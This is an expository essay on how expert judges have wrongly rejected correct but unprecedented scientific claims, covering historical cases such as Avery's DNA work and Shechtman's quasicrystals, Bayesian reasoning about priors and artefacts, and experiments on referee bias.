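# Expert rejection of correct but unprecedented scientific claims

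## What counts as a false rejection

Scientists judge one another's claims when they referee papers, edit journals, sit on funding committees and decide, mostly in private, which results deserve a second look. Sometimes leading scientists in a field have wrongly rejected a claim, largely because it did not fit what they already believed, and the field has later accepted it. Sociologists and historians of science have studied such cases since the early 1960s, usually under the name "resistance to discovery".

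The rejections of Ignaz Semmelweis and Alfred Wegener are especially well documented. In 1847 Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna maternity hospital, had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour, and deaths from childbed fever fell. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) recounts that most heads of European maternity clinics who responded to the news remained sceptical. Semmelweis died in 1865 without having won over most of his profession. In 1912 Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. Most geologists dismissed the idea until the 1960s, when evidence from the sea floor led them to the theory of plate tectonics.

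In 1983 two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, reported curved bacteria in the stomachs of patients with gastritis. They later argued that infection, not acid, caused most stomach ulcers. Specialists doubted them through the 1980s, but Warren and Marshall received a Nobel Prize in 2005. In 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman found an alloy, later classed as a quasicrystal, whose atoms had an order that the textbook definition of a crystal ruled out. Linus Pauling, one of the most famous chemists of his time, rejected the finding until he died in 1994. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

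In each episode, a qualified judge assessed an unprecedented claim. A qualified judge is someone with the training and standing to evaluate work in the field, such as a referee, an editor or a senior researcher. An unprecedented claim conflicts with, or has no place in, what the field accepts when the claim is made. The claim is either right or wrong, and the judge either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

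| | The judge accepts the claim | The judge rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is correct | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| The claim is wrong | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

A false rejection is a verdict against a correct claim, and a false acceptance is a verdict in favour of a wrong one. Nobody can check directly whether a claim is correct, so in practice the standard is what the field holds now, on far more evidence than the first judges had. Verdicts also change over time. Ernest Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, points out that biologists' opinion of natural selection went from early enthusiasm to wide scepticism around 1900 and back to general acceptance some decades later, so it makes little sense to ask whether "biology" rejected Darwin without naming a year.

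### Four meanings of rejection

People use the word "rejected" for several quite different acts, and much confusion about the famous cases comes from running them together.

A judge may hold that a claim is false, as happened with the chemist Michael Polanyi's theory of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. In the theory, published between 1914 and 1916, Polanyi assumed that the force on each molecule depended only on its position, not on the other gas molecules around it. *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, a 1972 essay by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, describes how the theory was received. Physicists had just discovered how large a part electrical forces play in the structure of matter, so the leading authorities believed that adsorption must be electrical too, and an electrical attraction could not work the way Polanyi assumed.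 They found the theory ridiculous despite his strong experimental evidence. Polanyi believed that defending it further would have ended his career if he had not had more palatable work to publish. His assumption became conceivable only in the 1930s, when quantum mechanics led to a new theory of the forces between molecules.

A milder verdict is that the claim is unproven. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute in New York reported that DNA extracted from one strain of pneumonia bacteria could give another strain a new hereditary trait. This was the first good evidence that genes consist of DNA, at a time when most biologists expected them to consist of protein. An eminent protein chemist at the same institute objected that a trace of protein in the extract might have caused the change. Someone who raises this kind of objection accepts that the claim could be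 true but wants a better experiment.

Journal referees and editors weigh a manuscript's importance and fit as well as its truth, and they have to guess at its potential without hindsight, as Casadevall and Fang (2009) note. A prestigious journal at first rejected Robert Mayer's statement of what is now called the first law of thermodynamics. Juan Miguel Campanario (1997) lists this among many such rejections in *¿Por qué a los científicos y a nuestros alumnos les cuesta tanto*. The harm they do depends on whether the author can publish elsewhere. In *resistance to scientific discovery*, a letter to Campanario, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (2004) thought it unimportant that *Science* and *Nature* were sometimes arbitrary, so long as innovative work could appear somewhere.

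Very often, nobody responds to a correct new claim at all. Gregor Mendel described the behaviour of hereditary units in 1865, and biologists took no notice for 35 years. In 1934 Enrico Fermi believed he had made elements heavier than uranium, and the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that he might instead have split the uranium nucleus. She was right, but physicists ignored the suggestion. Campanario and Martin (2004), in *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, attribute much of this neglect to a shortage of attention. A busy researcher who spends even a few hours on a stranger's theory has less time for necessary work, and if the theory succeeds, the stranger gets most of the credit. Lederberg, who had been through some disputes himself, thought it worse to be ignored than to be disputed.

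A rejection is false in the full sense only when an expert says that a correct claim is wrong. An expert who calls a claim "unproven" declines to accept it for now, and may be describing the evidence accurately even if the claim is true. A journal's refusal counts as a rejection of the claim if the referee thought the result must be wrong or lacked support, but not if the referee found the paper dull or better suited to another journal. Neglect involves no verdict, although the author may find the effect much the same.

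### Mistaken verdicts and unreasonable ones

A verdict can be tested against the facts as they came out, or against the evidence that the judge had, or could easily have got, at the time. It can fail the first test and pass the second. Hook thinks early scepticism about Noddack's suggestion and the bacterial theory of ulcers was defensible in this way until later work supported the claims. Noddack had offered no experiment of her own, and the nuclear reactions then known removed only small pieces from a nucleus.

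Polanyi made the same defence of the people who had rejected him, which gives it some weight. Half a century later, he wrote that the episode "could not have been avoided". He argued that scientists need a shared view of the nature of things to work together at all, and that they must presume evidence against that view is invalid, even when they cannot explain it away, in the hope that it will prove false or irrelevant. He added that cranks, frauds and bunglers constantly send papers to journals, and that editors would soon be swamped if they could not refuse a paper just because its conclusions looked unsound.

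This is a good argument for having a presumption, but a much weaker one for any particular strength of presumption. Polanyi's critics do not seem to have asked what evidence would have changed their minds. Lederberg got the balance about right when he called resistance indispensable but complained that scientists too often sort difficult work into black and white. Hook takes a firmer position, that the community is right to reject or ignore claims it cannot connect with accepted knowledge until supporting work "of a different nature" appears. Although a few people did not follow this advice in Avery's case, nobody would do the supporting work if every qualified person followed it.

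The same case shows how a reasonable verdict can become unreasonable without any change in its wording. Contamination was a fair worry in 1944. But enzymes that destroy protein left the effect intact, and later work showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA abolished it. Each result made it less plausible that the trace of protein was the cause. Hook mentions that the ecologist Barry Commoner still expressed scepticism about DNA's role in the 1960s, when the evidence that might once have justified it was long out of date.

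### Barber's sources of resistance and Stent's premature discoveries

The American sociologist Bernard Barber opened the modern study of this subject in 1961 with a paper in *Science*, *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*. He complained in the subtitle that scholars had examined religious and ideological resistance to science but had hardly looked at resistance from scientists themselves. Campanario repeats several of Barber's examples. In 1907 the chemist Emil Fischer told Otto Hahn after a lecture that he did not believe radioactivity could reveal the chemical properties of tiny amounts of a substance. Lord Kelvin suspected that X-rays were a hoax, and Joseph Henry resisted Ampère's theory of magnetism.

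Barber divided the sources of scientists' resistance to discoveries into cultural and social ones. The cultural sources were the theories scientists already held, their religious beliefs, and their convictions about proper method, such as a distaste for mathematics or a demand for a mechanical model. The social sources included the discoverer's low professional standing or position outside the specialty, rivalry between schools, and older scientists' habit of resisting younger ones. The list suggests possible causes of resistance but does not help much in predicting which claims will meet it. Several of the causes, such as seniority, would produce just as much resistance to claims that are wrong.

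Stent called a discovery premature if its implications cannot be connected "by a series of simple logical steps to canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge". His main example was Avery's result, whose importance Stent himself had failed to see when he entered the field in 1948.

The definition fits that example quite well. If DNA carries heredity, then DNA from different organisms must differ in some way that can hold information. Chemists in 1944 believed the opposite. According to the tetranucleotide hypothesis, DNA consisted of the same four units in equal amounts. Even after chemists realised how large the molecule was, most supposed that the four units repeated in a fixed order, which would make DNA as monotonous as starch. Avery's conclusion could not be derived from this chemistry. He knew this, and his paper called the chemical basis of the specificity of nucleic acids "as yet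 undetermined".

Geneticists did little with Avery's result before 1952. At a 1950 symposium for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one essayist out of twenty gave Avery more than a passing reference. By that year Erwin Chargaff had shown that DNA's four units occur in unequal proportions that vary between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 per cent of its DNA enters and at least 80 per cent of its protein stays outside. There was now a plausible explanation of how DNA could carry genetic information, through the order of the units along the chain, and opinion turned in Avery's favour within months.

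The episode can be read in other ways, and Lederberg argued with Stent about it at length. Hook explains it by who was able to judge the work. Other microbiologists soon repeated it in further species, while most geneticists studied higher organisms, had no training in biochemistry and could not assess the dispute over contamination. On that account, a claim could be premature in one field and unremarkable in a neighbouring one because accepted knowledge differed between them. Stent's definition therefore needs the words "in a given field", which is close to how Hook rewrites it.

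A more serious objection is that nobody can recognise prematurity until afterwards. Calling something a premature *discovery* implies that we already know it was true, and the missing steps become visible once someone has supplied them. Stent anticipated this objection and answered it with two claims he considered unresolved at the time. The first was a report by experimental psychologists that untrained animals acquired what a trained animal had learned when they were injected with or fed an extract of its tissues. The second was extrasensory perception. Neither could be connected to anything known about the brain, so both were premature in 1972, whether or not they were true. Stent thought neurophysiologists were right not to spend time checking the first claim.

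The answer succeeds, since judges can apply the criterion in advance. But the criterion then no longer distinguishes discoveries from other claims. It puts Avery's work on DNA in the same class as telepathy, so the label doesn't help a scientist decide which of the two deserves a year's work. Stent explained why claims of this kind are poorly received, but not how to tell which of them are correct.

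### The selection problem

Every mistaken rejection described so far is famous because the claim was eventually accepted, so these cases are a poor guide to how often rejection is wrong. *The puzzle of scientific progress* cites Wegener and John Snow, who proposed that contaminated water spread cholera, and concludes from such examples that people and institutions tend to resist disruptive ideas. That may be true, but scientists also resisted distinguished researchers whose claims failed, including Pauling when he promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer, Peter Duesberg when he denied that HIV causes AIDS, and Martin Fleischmann when he announced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Campanario and Martin, who contacted dozens of well-qualified critics of relativity, quantum theory and the big bang, acknowledge that scientists judge most such challenges wrong.

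Suppose a field receives 1,000 unprecedented claims, of which 20 are correct, and its judges reject 990, including 10 of the correct ones. About 1 per cent of their rejections are false, but they have rejected half of the correct claims, so they look excellent by one measure and poor by the other. Now suppose that the judges in another field reject only 40 claims, 10 of which are correct. A quarter of their rejections are false. A historian who collected only the correct claims that were rejected would find ten in each field, and could not tell from them that the proportion of false rejections differed.

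The stories may also undercount false rejections. They leave out correct claims that their authors abandoned and no one has since rediscovered, as well as ideas that cautious researchers never wrote down. Lederberg suspected that this private lowering of ambition was the worst consequence of peer review's failings. Estimating a rate of false rejection would require starting with all the claims that judges saw and following the failures as carefully as the successes.

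AI systems have begun to produce claims that no expert fully understands. Do qualified judges wrongly reject these claims or wrongly accept them? What happens when developers train the next systems on those verdicts?

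## How prior belief turns good evidence into a rejection

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to work out how strong Polanyi's presumption against unwelcome evidence should be. It uses two quantities. The prior is the probability a judge gives a claim before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In its simplest form the rule uses odds:

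odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose an expert gives a startling claim a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. She then reads about an experiment whose result is 50 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds rise to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5 per cent. The evidence is strong enough to take someone who started at even odds to 98 per cent, but she still thinks the claim is probably wrong. If the claim is correct, she has rejected it without making any mistake in her reasoning.

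If a second, independent experiment of equal strength gives the same result, the odds become 2,500 to 999 and the probability rises to about 71 per cent. A third would raise it to 99 per cent. A colleague who started at 1 in 100,000 and gave the same reports the same weight would be at only about 2 per cent after two experiments. Nobody can look up which prior is right, because an unprecedented claim has few similar predecessors from which to calculate a success rate.

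### The ceiling that artefacts set

The second experiment raised the judge's confidence in the claim to 71 per cent because it was independent of the first. Suppose that when the claim is false, an artefact of the instrument, sample or method still produces the result 2 per cent of the time. If the second laboratory uses the same method and materials, an artefact that appeared once will probably appear again, say 90 per cent of the time. The second result is then only about 1.1 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, and the judge's confidence rises only from 4.8 to 5.3 per cent.

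Artefacts also limit how far any single report can shift belief. Even if a true claim were certain to produce the data, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by 0.02, which is 50. A larger sample or a p-value of one in a million would not raise this limit, because both deal only with chance. Controls that ruled out nine tenths of artefacts would raise it to 500, and one report could then bring the judge's probability that the claim is true to 33 per cent. The enzyme tests on Avery's extract were controls against artefacts. When Linus Pauling attributed Shechtman's quasicrystal to ordinary crystals grown together, he was proposing an artefact that a cleaner repeat of the same measurement might not have excluded.

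*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a case in which further agreement even lowers confidence. Witnesses at a police line-up pick out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. In 1 per cent of line-ups, however, a flaw in the procedure leads 90 per cent of witnesses to pick the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. After the first few, each new identification lowers that probability, because it makes it more likely that the line-up was flawed.

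Working scientists may not weigh repeats this way. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) gave psychology researchers descriptions of four experiments on one theory. The participants' belief in the theory rose more after a direct replication, which repeats the original method, than after a conceptual one, which tests the same idea differently. A direct replication is the better check on chance, but it is also more likely to share any artefact in the original.

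### Hume on miracles

The philosopher David Hume made much the same argument in the section on miracles in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), though without the arithmetic. He wrote that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, takes this to mean that the event must be more probable than not once the witness has spoken. If a witness would be sure to report a real miracle, this roughly requires the chance of a false report to be smaller than the prior. For the judge with one report, the chance of a false report is 2 per cent and the prior is 0.1 per cent, so she disbelieves the report.

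Hume gave the example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, though they were true. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", since frost resembled nothing the prince had experienced. He thought very strong testimony could properly have changed the prince's mind.

Elsewhere Hume treated uniform past experience as a complete proof against a miracle. On one reading that Earman considers, this amounts to a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Scientists do not reason this way in practice. They have spent a great deal of time and money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever observed. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, pointed out in 1838 that with any prior above zero, enough independent witnesses will make the event probable. Even with a prior of one in a hundred million, five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 50, would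 make the event more likely than not. Philosophers still argue about how much of Hume's case survives, and Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls Earman's later and harsher treatment of it abusive and merciless.

Richard Price, who arranged the publication of Bayes's essay on probability, objected in 1768 that people readily believe a newspaper about which lottery ticket won, although any given ticket was very unlikely to win. Suppose there are 100,000 tickets and the paper misprints the winning number one time in a hundred. If a misprint is equally likely to produce any wrong number, the chance that it would produce the particular number printed is about one in ten million, and the reader can be 99 per cent sure the report is right. A very low prior therefore does no harm when an error would have had to produce one particular answer out of thousands by chance. The same applies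 to an unprecedented claim that correctly predicts, say, a measurement to several decimal places. Most artefacts are different, because contamination or a faulty control tends to produce the same simple result, an apparent effect, however improbable a real effect may be.

### Acting on a claim that is probably wrong

The judge at 5 per cent still has to decide what to do. Call the probability that the claim is correct p. If she accepts the claim, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false acceptance). If she rejects it, her expected cost is p × C(false rejection). Accepting is cheaper when the second of these is larger than the first, which rearranges to:

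p > C(false acceptance) / (C(false acceptance) + C(false rejection))

MacCoun's *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998) gives the same formula for a standard of proof. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for acting on a claim is 50 per cent. If a false rejection is 99 times as harmful as a false acceptance, the threshold is 1 per cent, and a judge who is 95 per cent sure that the claim is wrong should still act on it. Semmelweis's proposal was probably a case like this, since chlorine solution was cheap and women were dying. If a false acceptance is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 99 per cent, and a judge who is 71 per cent sure that the claim is right should believe it but not yet act on it.

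*When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?* (Djulbegovic and Hozo, 2007) applies this reasoning to a trial of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus, which its investigators stopped early, after enrolling 121 patients. By then 88 per cent of the patients on radiotherapy alone had died, against 59 per cent of those on both. The combined treatment had killed 2 per cent of the patients who received it, which put the ratio of benefit to harm at 13.5 and the threshold probability for accepting the result at 7 per cent. On a much more pessimistic count of deaths from the treatment, the ratio fell to 1.4 and the threshold rose to 41 per cent. The probability that the combination was better was 95 per cent on the first count and 80 per cent on the second, although the margin of error on the second included the threshold. Djulbegovic and Hozo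 admit that the harms are much harder to quantify outside medicine.

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what accepting it involves. Spending a week repeating an experiment, publishing a paper and rewriting a textbook have different thresholds, and a referee can sensibly recommend publishing a paper she thinks is probably wrong. Polanyi's presumption is a reason to disbelieve a claim, but only a weak reason to refuse a test that takes little effort.

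Even cheap tests and rare mistakes add up over many claims. Suppose judges see 10,000 unprecedented claims, of which 10 are right, and accept 60 per cent of the right ones and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. They accept 6 right claims and about 100 wrong ones. Although they reject 99 per cent of the wrong claims, about 94 per cent of the claims they accept are wrong. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) argued that the same thing happens across whole fields, where a positive finding is less likely to be true when fewer of the relationships that researchers test are real.

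Judges can move the threshold. The middle row below is the case just described, and the figures in the other two are equally hypothetical.

| Threshold | Share of right claims accepted | Share of wrong claims accepted | Right claims accepted | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 0.1% | 3 | 7 | about 10 |
| Middle | 60% | 1% | 6 | 4 | about 100 |
| Lenient | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 |

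Moving from the strict standard to the middle one lets in three more correct claims and about 90 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false rejection does at least 30 times as much harm as a false acceptance. Moving from the middle standard to the lenient one lets in another three correct claims and about 900 more wrong ones, which raises the required ratio to 300. With the same evidence, judges can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better evidence, for instance from controls that exclude more artefacts, can reduce both.

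### Do scientists rate evidence by its conclusion?

So far the judge has estimated the likelihood ratio independently of her prior. If she also rates the evidence as weaker because she finds the conclusion implausible, she counts her prior twice. Several experiments have tested whether scientists do this.

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) reports the best-known experiment on this effect. Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 referees from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a behaviourist psychology journal, and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it afterwards. Behaviourists firmly denied that it did. Every referee read the same introduction and method, but the rest of the manuscript differed between five groups. One group saw data that supported the behaviourist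 view. A second saw the same graph with two labels switched, so that the data contradicted that view. A third saw no results. The last two saw ambiguous data, with a discussion that favoured the behaviourist view for one group and opposed it for the other.

On a scale from 0 to 6, the referees rated the same method 4.2 on average when the results agreed with behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between accepting the paper with moderate revisions and either rejecting it or asking for major ones. Recommendations from referees who saw no results averaged 3.4, so agreeable results did not improve the paper's chances, while disagreeable results reduced them considerably. Papers with ambiguous data fared worst, whichever way the discussion leaned.

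The most interesting finding came from an accidental typing error in the manuscript, which had the experimenter dividing eight children into groups of three, an impossibility. Only 25 per cent of the referees who read results they agreed with pointed this out, compared with 71 per cent of those who read results they disagreed with. Each group had only about a dozen referees, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is wide. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes a much larger trial that found a similar pattern. In it, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper that differed only in the main finding. The reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments, and gave its methods lower scores. That trial tested for a preference for positive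 findings, not agreeable ones, but uneven scrutiny could explain both. People tend to take arguments they agree with at face value and pick apart the others, a mechanism Edwards and Smith (1996) studied in arguments about the death penalty.

Jonathan Koehler's 1993 paper came closer to the case of an unprecedented claim. In his first study, as MacCoun describes it, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two made-up issues and then showed them research of low or high quality. They rated research more highly when it agreed with their new beliefs, especially when those beliefs were strong.

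Koehler's second study used scientists on both sides of the dispute over telepathy. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38 per cent replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30 per cent replied, according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's account of the paper. Each respondent judged a hypothetical telepathy experiment. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the design, such as how well it separated the sender from the receiver. Both camps gave better ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs. The effect was stronger among the sceptics, though the difference between the camps was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

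It is unclear whether experience makes this better or worse. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that beliefs about a hypothesis affected psychologists' ratings more than students'. *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, a survey that included biologists, found that the most experienced biologists relied less on their priors than inexperienced researchers did.

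### Bias or sound inference

Some people think these scientists did nothing wrong. If a thermometer in a living room reads 300 degrees, the sensible conclusion is that the thermometer is broken, and a reader can similarly conclude that a startling paper is mistaken.

Suppose that one study in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and that a flawed study gives a startling result half the time, whether or not the claim is true. A sound study gives that result every time if the claim is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. A judge who initially gave the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true should, after seeing the result, raise the probability of a hidden flaw from 10 per cent to about 83 per cent. A judge who started at even odds should leave it at about 10 per cent. Both are reasoning correctly, and they can fairly rate the same study's quality very differently.

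But in this example the likelihood ratio is about 16 for both judges, because it already allows for hidden flaws. Both should multiply their odds by 16. The sceptical judge goes wrong only if she discounts the study again because she thinks it is probably flawed. Suppose the judge with the ratio of 50 cuts it to 5 because she finds the conclusion implausible. One report then raises her belief to 0.5 per cent instead of 5, and two raise it to 2.4 per cent instead of 71. She would need five independent reports to reach the belief that two should have produced. If she cut the ratio to 1 each time, no number of reports would change her belief, just as if her prior had been zero.

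The psychologist Charles Lord and colleagues had 48 students with firm views on capital punishment read two conflicting studies of it. MacCoun reports that the researchers criticized the students less for reading the studies in light of their beliefs than for treating this biased reading as grounds to strengthen those beliefs. Later studies repeatedly found biased ratings of evidence, but only weak support for the claim that people's beliefs grew stronger.

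People who move apart on the same evidence may still be reasoning well. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can happen if the two sides have different background beliefs. In an example from *polarization and disagreement*, Alice thinks that cramped handwriting points to suspect A and Bob thinks that it points to suspect B, so the same note pushes them in opposite directions. Such beliefs can justify a judge in reading the data differently, but the conclusion alone cannot. MacCoun draws nearly the same distinction, arguing that different priors and different consequences of error can justify different verdicts, but not different estimates of how strongly the data bear on the claim.

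A lower quality rating fits either account, so the ratings cannot show which of these things Mahoney's and Koehler's scientists were doing. The typing error is harder to excuse, because it appeared in every version and described an impossible step, which is a flaw whatever the results. It makes sense to check surprising papers more carefully, but reviewers then find the small flaws in correct unprecedented claims and let wrong conventional ones through. One remedy looks easy to apply. In a later experiment, Lord and colleagues removed the effect of prior belief by asking people how they would have judged the same study if it had come out the other way, whereas asking them to be unbiased made no difference.

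### Why more judges may not help

Editors usually deal with fallible judges by adding more of them, but this doesn't help when the judges share the same prior belief and interpret the evidence in the same way. If three judges each have a 40 per cent chance of rejecting a correct claim, and they err independently, the chance that all three reject it is only 6.4 per cent. But if all three initially give the claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, and the same report raises each judge's estimate to 5 per cent, all three will reject it even if it is correct. Their agreement then contains no more information than the verdict of any one of them.

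Mahoney's referees agreed poorly with one another, with a correlation of only 0.30 between their recommendations, although they had predicted 0.72. Averaging over more referees would have evened out these individual differences and made the verdicts look more reliable, but it would not have narrowed the gap between verdicts on results that fit the referees' beliefs and verdicts on results that didn't. Mahoney warned that referees could agree perfectly just by sharing the same biases. Similarly, if AI developers turned expert verdicts into a reward signal, the score that determines which outputs a model is trained to produce more often, adding experts with the same prior would make the signal steadier but no more accurate.

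Discussion among the judges can make things worse. MacCoun reviews research finding that one correct member seldom persuades the rest of a group without some support, and that a majority has more influence than its numbers warrant when the group has no agreed way to prove an answer. He and his colleagues also found that groups often amplify a bias their members share. Ancient Jewish law had a rule that suits this problem. If all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin voted to convict in a capital case, the defendant went free. Gunn and colleagues calculate that in their line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely better than chance.

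An extra judge is most useful when she has a different prior or can bring different evidence. The microbiologists were judges of this kind for Avery's claim about DNA.

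## Quasicrystals: a result that the definition of a crystal ruled out

The first people to judge Dan Shechtman's alloy had a mathematical proof that no crystal could have the symmetry he reported, which gave them stronger grounds for doubt than a low prior. Both the proof and his observation were correct. The mistake was the assumption that all crystals are periodic, which the proof relied on and few crystallographers had ever had reason to examine.

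### The proof against five-fold symmetry

In the classical picture, the atoms of a crystal form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals in three directions. The repeats define a lattice, an infinite grid of points in which any point can be reached from any other by taking whole numbers of three basic steps, forwards or backwards. An object has five-fold symmetry about an axis if it looks the same after a fifth of a turn (72 degrees).

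Suppose that a rotation through an angle θ leaves the lattice unchanged. It must then turn each of the three basic steps into a whole-number combination of the same steps. A matrix that describes the rotation in terms of those steps therefore contains only whole numbers, and its trace, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, is a whole number too. The trace of a rotation is the same in any system of coordinates. In ordinary perpendicular coordinates, with one of them along the axis of rotation, it is

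1 + 2 cos θ

A rotation through an angle θ can be a symmetry of a periodic crystal only if 2 cos θ is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, which correspond to rotations through 180, 120, 90, 60 and 0 degrees. A periodic crystal can therefore have only two-fold, three-fold, four-fold and six-fold axes, a rule called the crystallographic restriction. Five-fold and ten-fold axes are excluded because the trace of the rotation matrix, 1 + 2 cos θ, is not a whole number for either. It is about 1.618 for a rotation of 72 degrees and 2.618 for one of 36 degrees.

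The theorem applies only to lattices, so to apply it to a real solid, a crystallographer has to know that the atoms form a lattice. The evidence for that came from diffraction. When X-rays or electrons pass through a crystal, the waves scattered by its atoms reinforce one another in certain directions and cancel in the rest, producing a pattern of sharp spots. Every periodic structure produces such spots. Crystallographers also believed that only periodic structures do, a belief that Gratias and Quiquandon call "a widely accepted fallacy" in *Discovery of quasicrystals* (2019). Denis Gratias, a French crystallographer, co-authored the paper that announced Shechtman's discovery.

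The function cos x + cos(√2 x) shows, in one dimension, that a structure can give sharp diffraction spots without repeating. Diffraction in effect separates a structure into its component waves, so a structure with this profile would give sharp spots for just two wavelengths. The structure never repeats because no distance is a whole number of both wavelengths. Mathematicians call such functions quasiperiodic and had studied them long before 1982. Cahn (2001), in *Quasicrystals*, explains that a quasiperiodic structure is a slice through a periodic one in more dimensions, where the restriction on rotational symmetry is looser. In four dimensions, a rotation can turn one plane by 72 degrees and another by 144. Its trace, 2 cos 72° + 2 cos 144°, is exactly −1, so a four-dimensional lattice can have five-fold symmetry.

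The evidence that all crystals were periodic looked overwhelming. In the 70 years after Max von Laue performed the first X-ray diffraction experiment in 1912, researchers studied hundreds of thousands of crystals and found no exceptions, according to *Quasi-Periodic Crystals* (Shechtman, 2013). Textbooks came to define crystals as periodic. One from 1959 called a crystal "a solid composed of atoms arranged in a pattern periodic in three dimensions".

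But the evidence was weaker than the number of samples suggests. As Cahn points out, the usual method of working out a crystal's structure assumed periodicity. Crystallographers could also explain away specimens that did not fit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011) recounts that many of them realised, when they read about Shechtman's alloy, that they had seen similar patterns and attributed them to intergrown crystals. They knew of some real exceptions, called modulated crystals, but could treat these as slightly distorted periodic crystals.

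### The search for twins

In 1982 Shechtman was on sabbatical from the Technion in Haifa at the US National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studying rapidly solidified aluminium alloys. On 8 April he looked at an alloy containing 25 per cent manganese by weight and saw rings of ten evenly spaced bright spots in its diffraction pattern. He wrote "10 Fold ???" in his logbook. When he tilted a grain of the alloy, he found that it had the symmetry of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and six five-fold axes. A diffraction pattern taken along one of those axes has ten-fold symmetry.

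The obvious explanation was twinning, in which ordinary crystals grow together at an angle. Five wedges of a cubic crystal almost fill the space around a line, since each spans 70.5 degrees and a fifth of a circle is 72. Their overlapping diffraction patterns can imitate a five-fold axis. Shechtman knew this from earlier work, and in NIST's *The Nobel Moment* he recalls spending the afternoon looking for the twins so that he could record them and forget about it.

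Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) describes how Shechtman tested whether the grain consisted of twins. He first made images with the electrons from one diffraction spot at a time. With twins, different spots would have lit up different parts of the grain, but the same region lit up each time. He then narrowed the beam to a few tens of nanometres and still got the complete pattern. Twins smaller than the beam could have escaped this test, as he concedes in *The Discovery of Quasi-Periodic Materials* (2018), the slides of his Nobel lecture. But twins of ordinary crystals produce rows of evenly spaced spots, and his pattern had none.

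### From observation to publication

John Cahn, the materials scientist who had invited Shechtman to the Bureau, was one of the first to hear of the pattern. Hargittai (2024), in *Tribute to the support groups in the quasicrystal discovery*, quotes Cahn as recalling that he told Shechtman not to bother him because this was clearly twinning. They discussed which experiments could decide the question, but Cahn did not see the full data until 1984. He later said that if he had seen them on the first day, they would not have wasted two years. Shechtman remembers Cahn as more encouraging. In his account, Cahn told him that the material was telling them something and challenged him to find out what, though Cahn may well have said both things on different days.

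Cahn's first verdict was fully a false rejection, because he said the interpretation was wrong. This was a sensible guess about a pattern he had only heard described. Stopping at that guess was much less sensible, because Shechtman already had the results that later changed Cahn's mind.

Shechtman said that another colleague brought him a textbook to prove that the pattern was impossible, and that his group leader called him a disgrace and asked him to leave the group. Gratias and Quiquandon write that the experts he consulted repeated that crystals cannot have five-fold symmetry, which he already knew, and concluded that he must have seen twinned crystals.

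Shechtman did not submit a paper in those two years because he wanted an explanation first, so no journal turned him down. He had no explanation until 1984, when Ilan Blech, one of his former professors at the Technion, proposed a model in which icosahedra of atoms were joined at random but all faced the same way. The model was wrong, but its simulated diffraction patterns were close enough to the real ones to give Shechtman the confidence to publish.

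That summer he and Blech sent a manuscript to the *Journal of Applied Physics*, which rejected it. In the rejection letter, which Hargittai quotes, the editor, Lester Guttman, wrote that the paper would not reach the right audience in his journal and that "this is not a comment on the technical quality of your work". Popular accounts treat the decision as a rejection of quasicrystals. The letter does not support that reading, although an editor who disbelieved a paper might write the same thing out of politeness.

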